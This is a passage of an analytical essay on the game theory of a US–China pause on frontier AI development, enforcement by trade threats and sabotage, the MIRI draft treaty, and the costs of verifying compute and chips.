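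Both examples are trust dilemmas, but they require different levels of trust. In the first, a state needs 11 percent confidence that its rival will show restraint, because mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as mutual racing. In the second, it needs more than 90 percent, because the only benefit of mutual restraint is avoiding disaster. Showing that states are in a trust dilemma therefore doesn't show that enforcement would cost little.

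### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman accept the decisive advantage for the sake of argument, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question it in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. They suggest that a state with AI at step thirty on some scale of capability might dominate a state at step fifteen, but not necessarily one at step twenty-nine. A decisive advantage would then require a large lead, which is hard to keep. Followers can learn from the leader's models more cheaply than the leader can improve them. A follower might also steal the leader's model, since AI companies generally rank at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers. It could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

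AI that rapidly improves itself might still open up a long lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this speed would also raise the risk of losing control, and a state that has lost control of its AI cannot use its lead. They do not consider any of these points conclusive. Easy theft reduces what a leader could gain by cheating on an agreement, but it also helps a cheating follower catch up.

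They express the whole argument as a series of changes to a state's payoffs, whose order matters more than their size.

| Stage of the argument | Both restrain themselves | Race alone | Both race | Restrain itself alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
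| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Doubts about the prize are not enough to produce a trust dilemma. In the third row, if a state's rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing never leaves it worse off. Only the last row gives it a reason to hold back, and the extra value there comes from cooperation that already works. Someone who doubts that states could enforce an agreement has no reason to assume that value.

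Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that a state that starts racing may cause the race it fears. In July 2025 they thought no true race had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. That view has been harder to defend since the US and Chinese governments both dismissed a slowdown in September 2026.

### Four outcomes, and a follower that races alone

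Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad an AI catastrophe would have to be for self-interest to lead states to pause. In their model, a leader and a follower compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once between pausing and racing. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which would be ruinous for both states, while a winner that paused has no chance of losing control.

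Four quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is what both states suffer in a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, describes how loosely the result depends on capability. When σ is small, even a slight head start nearly guarantees victory.

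If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. Let q be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state will also pause when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − q) − 1.

If its rival races, it will pause only when

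C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − q) − 1.

Applying both conditions to both states yields four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption both race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, each will do whatever it expects the other to do. In Subversion the leader pauses and the follower races. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas place the boundaries at these values of C:

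| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73 percent | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88 percent | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, is the difficult case for the view that self-interest will hold an agreement together. In the bottom row, when C is 2, the follower has only a 12 percent chance of winning if both states pause. Racing alone raises that chance to 38 percent, and the follower accepts the added danger because a safe defeat is worth nothing to it. The leader knows this and still pauses. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but it also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 percent, because the leader will probably still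 win and will do so safely. A leader's sincere wish to pause is therefore no evidence that its follower will pause too.

The doubts of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum matter most here, because a smaller prize makes restraint easier. Between equal states, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the minimum C at which a mutual pause can hold from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ has almost the same effect, since a sprint is then less likely to decide the result. The 15 percent risk is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. If the risk were 5 percent, C would have to be at least 2.9.

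With W at 1, a C of 1.6 means that a government sees the gap between defeat and catastrophe as 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. A government that thought defeat and catastrophe equally bad would have a C of zero, and both states would race in every row of the table. Katzke and Futerman attribute roughly this attitude to states when they rank subjection to a rival alongside extinction as a worst case. They can still argue for restraint because they count the danger of war and assume that mutual restraint leaves both states secure. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state still wins when both pause, so the "pause" is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, and it offers a weak follower very little. A pause that stopped the contest would be worth more to the follower.

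Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They point to public letters from scientists, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. These are good evidence of concern, but they don't show that governments fear catastrophe enough to give up the prize, which the model requires. President Trump's view that whoever wins with AI wins suggests a high W as much as a low C.

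### The suicide region

All of these arguments rest on the premise that a worse catastrophe gives states more reason to hold back. Tan (2026) disputes this premise in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that if both states suffer the same disaster whoever causes it, the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to go first.

Tan considers the last stage of a race, when either state could deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI that works safely, π the probability that it does, D the cost of a disaster to each state, and I the cost of deployment. S is the share of the benefits that goes to the state that comes second. The state that deploys first can expect

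(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose that V is 20, π is 80 percent, D is 100, I is 10 and the second state gets nothing. Deploying first is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and coming second is worth −20, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 1,000, the two figures become −194 and −200, and it still deploys. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the suicide region. The region grows with D because a larger disaster makes deployment an expected loss at more values of V without reducing the incentive to go first.

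A limited AI disaster would therefore not end the race merely by persuading governments that D was high. It could speed the race up if each government believed its own system was safer than its rival's. Going first would then be worth an additional D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety, so a government would have more reason to hurry the more it feared a disaster.

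Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about whether a state's restraint changes the risk. Tan assumes the rival will race, so a state that waits only lets the rival deploy, with the same chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues assume that restraint reduces the danger even if the rival races, because the careful state may win, and that the danger disappears if both are careful. But Tan's extra term becomes negative if a state's own hurried system would be less safe than its rival's, and a larger D is then a reason to wait.

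Tan makes a similar contrast with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the American think tank RAND. In Tan's summary, the report finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says the results differ because the report models states deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan models states already in one.

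An agreement is meant to change what Tan holds fixed. Tan accepts that if inspectors can show the rival is far from deployment, a state can stop worrying about being second and give proper weight to the risk of disaster. Waiting then has value again. But this protection weakens as the technology matures. If a lagging state learns that its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system, and good monitoring would alert it sooner. Tan's model is therefore a poor guide to an early pause that both states can verify, though it better describes what happens when such a pause breaks down.

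Tan proposes that the states share the benefits. In the example where D is 100, the state that came second would have to receive 40 percent of the benefits to keep either state from deploying earlier than is best for the two together. If D is 1,000, it would need almost 49 percent. Tan also considers making the first state post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification, but the full deposit would be twice what the disaster would cost each state, which no government could pay.

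### Agreements that enforce themselves

Sharing discoveries can also give a follower something to lose by cheating. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a bargain in which a follower gives up research on the most powerful AI and the leader shares its less advanced discoveries. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over something older, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing, or the follower resumes that research, both go back to racing.

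The follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure of reaching the most powerful AI first. Both face fewer accidents because only the leader is testing new systems. No outside authority has to punish a state that breaks the bargain, since that state loses these benefits.

The bargain works only when both states prefer it to a race. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, it holds if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower only one behind prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader. If the follower is three or more behind, the leader is so confident of winning that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. When the penalty for losing the race is reduced from 4 to 1 per period, the leader refuses to share however far behind the follower is. Higher stakes can therefore help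 this kind of agreement, because they make the leader willing to share its discoveries in exchange for the follower's restraint.

Paying the follower in money is often less reliable than sharing technology, which keeps the follower close enough to remain a threat. A follower that takes cash and does no research falls further behind, until its threat to resume the race no longer worries the leader, who can then stop paying. The follower can foresee this, so it starts racing before that happens. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal may fail before it begins.

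Stafford and Trager also model a case in which the follower can do research in secret and the leader can't check. The bargain can still hold if the most powerful AI is many periods away, or if accidents are likely or very harmful, because a follower that cheated would pay for research and risk an accident that exposed its cheating, when it could get the leader's discoveries for free. In another version, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, and the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a leader that has had bad luck may have no discovery to share, and the follower can't tell this from cheating.

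These results show that some agreements could survive with very little monitoring. Under this bargain, though, the leader continues towards the most powerful AI and the follower accepts that it will get there second, so it is not a pause. Beijing would have to accept the American lead openly, and Washington would have to share technology that it now tries to keep from China. The condition that the most powerful AI be far off also doesn't fit the situation that worries advocates of a pause. In Gan's calibration, that AI is only 18 months of full-speed work away.

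For an agreement that restrains both states, the question is how much a state gains by breaking it first. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements based on AI chips with a built-in security processor. It could let the owner prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing, or it could make the chip refuse forbidden work. They assume that once one state cheats and the other finds out, both race. If the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning is worth U, losing is worth nothing, and a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, a state has no reason to cheat as long as

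U × (1 − d) × (its chance of winning if it cheats first) < 1.

With U at 1.5 and d at 10 percent, cheating pays only if the cheater has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If the other state detects the violation quickly, the cheater's chance should be much closer to even. If d were above one third, cheating wouldn't pay even for a state that was certain to win.

The result depends heavily on U, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.5 as a compromise. A state content with its present position would have a U near 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might have a U between 2 and 10. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, even instant detection fails to make restraint worthwhile once U exceeds about 2.2, because a state would then value an even race more than the agreement.

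Aarne and Petrie think an agreement is probably less safe if chips enforce its rules than if they only verify compliance, even though enforcement would keep a government from simply deciding to break the rules. If chips only verify compliance, a state that detects cheating can immediately put its own chips to unrestricted use, so the cheater gains little. If chips block forbidden work, a state that secretly finds a way around the block can race ahead while its rival's chips remain locked. It might even veto the software update that would fix the flaw or unlock the rival's chips.

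Under an agreement that is verified but not enforced by hardware, both states would hold large stocks of chips that they could turn to forbidden work overnight, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would be sudden and reckless. That prospect could make them less willing to cheat, since it raises d. Hardware enforcement would be more stable if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours, before the other side could respond. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find that particularly plausible.

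## The case for holding an agreement together by threats

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" Diplomats were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect a violation. Iklé pointed out that a state that expected to be caught might still cheat if it thought it could discourage, get around or absorb the other side's reaction.

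In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) divided possible reactions to a violation into four kinds: an outcry from world opinion, a political response by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. He expected little from the first two. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé thought that world opinion forgets quickly, and that the injured government may prefer protecting its other policies to confronting a violation it can no longer prevent.

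Iklé also doubted that restoration would deter anyone. If the worst that can happen to a cheater is a return to its position before the treaty, its attitude will be "heads you lose, tails we're even". In an AI agreement, restoration means the compliant state restarts its development, as in Gan's model. That may deter a state that much prefers mutual restraint to a race, but a state that expects to do nearly as well in a race has little to lose. To deter such a state, the others would have to leave it worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé warned that this would require a "double sacrifice" from the enforcers, who must spend more on defence and risk fiercer military competition.

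### What a punishment is worth, and who pays for it

Gan's payoffs can show how far punishment might replace monitoring. Suppose that a cheater caught within the response window ends up in a race, as before, and also suffers a penalty P. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of catching it in time is at least

(T − C)/(T − R + P).

The results below use a response window of 12 months and Gan's values of 3.2 for T, 2.5 for C and 1.0 for R.

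| Penalty | Chance of timely detection needed | Cost of monitoring to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 percent | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 26 percent | 0.68 |
| 1 | 22 percent | 0.56 |
| 2 | 17 percent | 0.41 |

With a penalty of 1, the states could still afford adequate monitoring in month 24 of a pause, whereas without a penalty the agreement fails in month 18.9. A threat that works also costs little, since nobody has to carry it out. But a state considering cheating will discount a threat it doubts. If it thinks the other state is only 50% likely to impose a penalty of 2, it will treat the penalty as 1.

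A government considering cheating has good reason to doubt that the enforcer will carry out its threat, because the enforcer acts only after the violation and punishment is costly for it too. If punishment has a probability p of bringing the cheater back into the agreement, an enforcer that ignores its reputation will accept a cost of no more than p(C − R). In Gan's example, a 20 percent chance of success would justify a cost of up to 0.3. An enforcer that expects to make more threats in future might accept a higher cost to make those threats credible.

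Having many possible enforcers can make enforcement less likely. Suppose ten states would each gain 3 if a violation were stopped, and any one of them could stop it at a cost of 2. Each would act if it were the only one able to, but it does better if another state acts, so all ten may wait. If the cost is 5, no state will act alone, even though the ten together would gain 30.

Roberts found that in the nuclear non-proliferation regime, Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little in Iraq's. Allies may also find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to help punish a violator. An agreement between the United States and China would have an obvious enforcer on each side, but chip sanctions would also need the help of countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies would lose the sales.

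### Throttling trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

This threat is meant to obtain an agreement. Washington could use it again to punish a violation only if it had restored trade in the meantime, because a government that has already cut off most trade has little left to withhold. Beijing would also need to believe that signing and complying would keep trade open. Otherwise it would expect a trade war whatever it did.

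The cost to the United States depends on how much trade it restricts. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026) estimates that a sharp or complete separation of the American and Chinese economies would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. A narrower or temporary restriction would cost less, not counting Chinese retaliation. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China depends less on the American market than it used to and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. The Asia Society concludes that this retaliation has turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage.

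Some evidence suggests that Washington would hesitate to carry out a threat. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributes a loosening of American chip controls to fear of disrupted trade. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy between the two. If Washington treats its controls as negotiable, Beijing may expect it to bargain over a punishment too.

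Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, is more confident. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he believes the United States has "escalation dominance" in a trade war, meaning it can keep raising the stakes to levels China cannot match. Even if he is right about the economics, an American president would have to accept losses at home for an AI agreement. In another ChinaTalk discussion, a speaker called a possible Chinese threat to shut the chipmaker TSMC out of China's market "very empty" because carrying it out would cause more pain. By the same reasoning, Washington's most believable threats are to withhold goods that China would miss much more than American companies would miss the sales.

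The main advantage of trade restrictions over sabotage is that nobody is likely to mistake a tariff for the start of a military attack. Beijing could still mistake it for an attempt to hold China back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could be such an attempt. Thorbecke wants the talks kept apart from the economic contest, whereas Goldstein and Salib would link the two. Washington could reduce the confusion by publishing in advance which violation would trigger which trade restriction, and what would end it. Tariffs are hard to fit into such a schedule. *The hidden tradeoffs of using Trump's tariffs as leverage with China* (Brookings, 2026) describes the existing ones as a stack of measures under different legal authorities, each with its own coverage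 and exemptions.

Trade restrictions also work slowly. A state that expected a decisive lead within months might accept a year of lost exports, especially if it thought nobody would dare to keep the restrictions in place once it had that lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage could stop the forbidden work itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project. They might start by covertly interfering with a training run, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and bomb the building as a last resort. Because every large project is exposed to such attacks, no state should expect its attempt to succeed.

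Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position, with or without a treaty. To make it more stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection that a rival doesn't attack a harmless project. A treaty would help by defining what provokes an attack. Two governments could at least use evidence to argue about whether a training run exceeded an agreed number of operations, whereas "a bid for dominance" is a matter of opinion.

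The enforcer has a stronger reason to carry out this threat than a trade threat, because successful sabotage removes the danger. In Gan's payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 and a restarted race is worth 1.0. If sabotage would either restore mutual restraint or start a war as bad as an AI catastrophe, worth 0, a government with these preferences would choose sabotage unless the chance of war was above 60 percent. Few governments would knowingly accept such a high risk of war with a nuclear power, and a cheater might expect the enforcer to hold back.

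The enforcer would also have to know what to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the United States and China might avoid war if China doesn't see enough of a secret American project to know what it is. A threat of sabotage is also weak against a project that nobody has found, so it can't replace monitoring. Because the deterrence is mutual, the enforcer must leave its own data centres open to attack. If it hid them underground, its rival could reasonably conclude that it was preparing to break the agreement.

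The target could easily mistake sabotage for wider aggression. An attack on a power station that supplies a data centre might look like the first move in a war, and the target would have to decide quickly how to respond. The enforcer might also be wrong about the violation, or the target might blame a rival for an accidental fire. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states losing a race to superintelligence regularly turned to direct military conflict.

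Researchers disagree widely about how likely states are to start a conflict to stop a rival's AI project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among those who think it most likely, and Burdette and colleagues among those who think it least likely. If Burdette and colleagues are right, this kind of war is less of a danger, but a cheater also has less reason to fear sabotage.

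### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that combines economic pressure with sabotage. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable general AI, potentially for decades. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. It would also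 restrict research that would lead to superintelligence or undermine verification.

The coalition would respond to a violation in stages:

1. It starts with diplomatic pressure, trade restrictions, economic sanctions and visa bans.
2. If these fail, it uses cyberattacks to interrupt the project.
3. It then seizes or disables the hardware, and in extreme cases destroys it.

These measures apply to members and outsiders alike. A member that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets it could use to build superintelligence. If it races afterwards, the coalition can still act against it. A member therefore cannot escape punishment simply by withdrawing, although a state that has decided to leave may not help dismantle its data centres.

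The coalition has to deal with outsiders because a pause by the leaders gives others time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Members would deny outsiders advanced chips and the machines that make them, ban imports of their AI services, and threaten to arrest researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses.

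Members would still have to watch the countries that stayed out. In a separate post on non-members, MIRI acknowledges that even an outsider with no dangerous project requires costly monitoring, and that this discourages others from joining. For example, if 50 countries had enough chips to matter, watching each outsider cost one unit, and members split the cost equally, two founders would each pay 24 units. With 10 members the share would fall to 4, and with 25 it would fall to 1, so every country would rather join late. MIRI expects the United States, China and other large economies to pay for much of the early work and to help poorer members afterwards. That is plausible if the founders are as frightened as MIRI thinks they should be, but it is a poor fit for governments that in September 2026 dismissed even a slowdown.

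The threat is believable against a small country that depends on the coalition for its chips, because the members are far stronger and have a lot to gain by stopping a dangerous project. It is much less believable against the United States or China. Both are founding members of the council that would govern the agreement, so either country would help run the body that judged it. The last stage of enforcement would also mean an attack by one nuclear power on another. MIRI also recognises that members with their own chips may leave the agreement and join the race if they are not certain they can stop a forbidden project.

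The draft lets countries keep their chips, which makes enforcement harder because a state could quickly turn them to forbidden work. Scher and colleagues say that if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version to preserve the use of existing AI. As a result, the coalition must be ready to act at short notice for as long as the agreement lasts.

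Publishing the stages in advance would make consenting members less likely to mistake them for unprovoked aggression. But a country that never signed the treaty would have good grounds for calling it an attack if the coalition disabled its data centre. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents for pressure on outsiders and violators, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so its case is better evidence that states will punish than that punishment works.

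### Reassuring a rival that fears the leader

A threat deters only if complying is safer than defying it. A follower that expects the leader to crush it eventually may attack while it still can. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained AI powerful enough to do so. They call this strategy restraint. Unlike a pause, restraint allows the United States to build the AI, so it matters most for a pacing deal that leaves the leader ahead.

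Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, AI may make whatever a country has pledged less significant to it. A country could deposit 5 percent of its annual output with a third party as a guarantee of good behaviour, but if AI then made its economy ten times larger, the deposit would be worth only half a percent of annual output. Second, the country's leaders may be replaced, or may want different things once they have overwhelming strength, so a rival that believes their promise now might still fear what the country will do later.

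Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help much, because an aggressive state would spend it too. Such a state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until its AI is ready. A public promise is somewhat better, since breaking it damages a government's reputation, but a state that could dominate the world might not care about its reputation, and its voters might forgive the broken promise.

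Patell and Guest prefer to combine several measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave. It could require the president to consult Congress before any first strike, including a covert one, and let more members of Congress see secret programmes for weapons developed with AI. None of these measures would be enough alone, and a sudden change in the rules for secret weapons might suggest to Beijing that the United States was about to have such weapons.

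More radical measures would punish the United States for breaking the promise or make it unable to do so. It could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. For these measures to work, the host would have to act before American forces reached the chips, and engineers would have to define aggression in terms a machine could recognise. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

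Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure what the United States can do. To see a threat to its survival, the rival must believe that AI can give one state decisive power, that the United States is on course to get that power, and that it would use it to destroy others. If the rival gives each step a 50 percent chance, given the steps before it, it puts the overall risk at 12.5 percent. Lowering the chance of the last step to 25 percent would cut the overall risk to about 6 percent, which might be enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance may also have to last only until the rival catches up.

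### Bargaining over second place

A follower that no longer fears destruction may still refuse to stay behind. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) explains why a lasting agreement can strengthen this refusal. In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over the terms of a deal and then enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A long relationship gives them more to lose by cheating, but it also gives each more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will have to live with those terms for years.

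Suppose a follower gets 1 a year without an agreement, 1.5 under an agreement that keeps it in second place, and 2 under one that lets it catch up. The agreement will end on a fixed date, no matter when the states sign it. If that date is two years away, the follower gains by holding out only if the leader gives in within a year. If it is ten years away, the follower gains if the leader gives in within five. Goldstein and Salib's trade threat would shorten the delay. If throttling trade cut the follower's yearly payoff without an agreement from 1 to 0.5, then in the ten-year case the follower would gain only if the leader gave in within about three years and four months. That is still a long time in AI development, and the leader would be paying for the trade restrictions throughout.

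Plan A, the proposed pause that Gan also criticises, would offer China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman expects Washington to reject these concessions, and Beijing to hold out for them and regard an agreement without them as "technologically enforced containment". Better inspections wouldn't help if no division of the benefits were acceptable to both governments.

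The Cold War precedent may not reassure Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls mentioning to a counterpart in Beijing how slowly nuclear coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union grew. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." In an analysis of how Trump should approach the talks, the Council on Foreign Relations considers China far less likely to accept limits on its own AI development than it was to agree in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons.

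Strong enforcement makes bargaining harder, because a follower that can't easily escape bad terms has more reason to refuse them at the start. A short, renewable agreement would bind the follower for less time. But if companies kept installing chips during the pause, the leader would have less time to respond to cheating when the states negotiated the renewal than when they first signed.

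## What monitoring AI development would cost

Every argument so far depends on the cost of monitoring, but the only figure for it has been one Gan chose for illustration. No one seems to have published an estimate of the full cost of monitoring any AI agreement between the United States and China. Researchers have published designs for monitoring systems, prices for some parts, and guesses about how many years each design would take to build.

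Monitoring would burden states in three ways. They would spend money and staff time on inspectors, instruments and research. Inspections could expose their secrets. They would also forgo some useful AI, because the rules that are easiest to check often ban AI that no one fears. Negotiators can reduce one burden by accepting more of another. For example, sending people into laboratories saves money on instruments but exposes secrets. A blanket ban needs few inspectors but requires states to give up the most AI.

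### What inspectors have to find out

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that each state declares its large computing sites and what it uses them for. "Large" means thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Inspectors then have four questions to answer:

1. Did the declared work happen as the state described it?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
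3. Did the declared chips do anything else?
4. Does the state have other large collections of chips that it didn't declare?

A monitoring system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation under each of the first three questions, but only a 20 percent chance of finding undeclared chips. Their chance of catching a careful cheater is then about 20 percent. Raising the other three figures to 95 percent would barely change that, so states can't save money by doing only the easy parts of monitoring well.

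The high threshold saves money because inspectors can ignore universities, hospitals and small companies, whose computing is too limited to train a frontier model. But this would leave compliance with most rules about small-scale work unchecked.

### Counting the chips

Chips are easier to track than the computations they run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a chip register that needs no new technology. Each government lists the data centres that hold AI chips, with the number and owner of the chips in each. Inspectors visit, compare a random sample of chips with the list, and install cameras to detect any removal between visits. Owners report every sale or move. New chips enter the register at the factory, which is manageable because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

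Scher and Thiergart estimated, from earlier research and discussions with experts, that states could set up a register in less than a year if they had the political will, but they did not estimate what it would cost. Counting the chips should cost less than their number suggests, because inspectors can check a sample. If 1 percent of the chips on a site's list are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the list has 30,000 chips or 300,000. Most of the expense would come from visiting every site often enough.

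The first declaration is the hardest to check, because millions of AI chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. Inspectors could compare it with manufacturers' sales records, intelligence reports and what employees tell them. They could also search for undeclared buildings, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to find only very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 chips. IFP thinks intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the work if governments wanted an agreement before better tools were ready. The agencies' budgets are largely secret, and states would spend part of the money even without an agreement.

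Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server's request must come from less than 150 kilometres away. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips protected their keys well enough against a major state. They thought secure location reporting was at least two years away, and that it would then take more than a year for new chips to make up most of the stock. A tamper-resistant device fitted beside existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

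Those estimates are now two years old, and in 2026 IFP found that most of the promising verification technologies still had no working prototype. The estimates are in years of serious effort, and most of that effort has not yet begun.

Better security might also require new chips. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's hardware after manufacture, so Baker and colleagues warn that states might have to replace millions of chips before they could rely on built-in checks. They calculate that replacing 4 million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, a figure meant only to give a sense of scale. The number of chips comes from an estimate of Nvidia's shipments in 2023, and there are many more chips now. But owners retire old chips as better ones appear, and a state that waited for them to do so would pay only the extra cost of the security features.

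### Sending in people

Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing, and according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, standing next to them reveals almost nothing more without special tools. Inspectors therefore need the operator's records, or help from people who know what the operator is doing.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could read messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but not change them. They could also question staff, examine whichever jobs used the most compute, and have AI systems search the records for possible violations. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes, so there would be little to build.

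Choussat and Khoja call this low cost but give no figure. Salaries are unlikely to be the obstacle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two states together kept 20 inspectors at each of 100 sites and spent $500,000 a year on each inspector. The total would be $1 billion a year. That would buy only about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each, fewer than many single projects use.

Employees could also report violations. Baker and colleagues found that developers had named 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Hiding a large violation might therefore require hundreds of people to stay silent. A treaty could require companies to send staff on regular visits to an office that the other side controlled, so that the employer couldn't tell which visitor had reported something. It could also offer rewards to whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange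 Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded them about $600 million in 2023.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews simple enough to start soon, but they do not estimate how often these would expose a violation by a determined state. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so inspectors will have fewer possible witnesses.

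### Measuring the work

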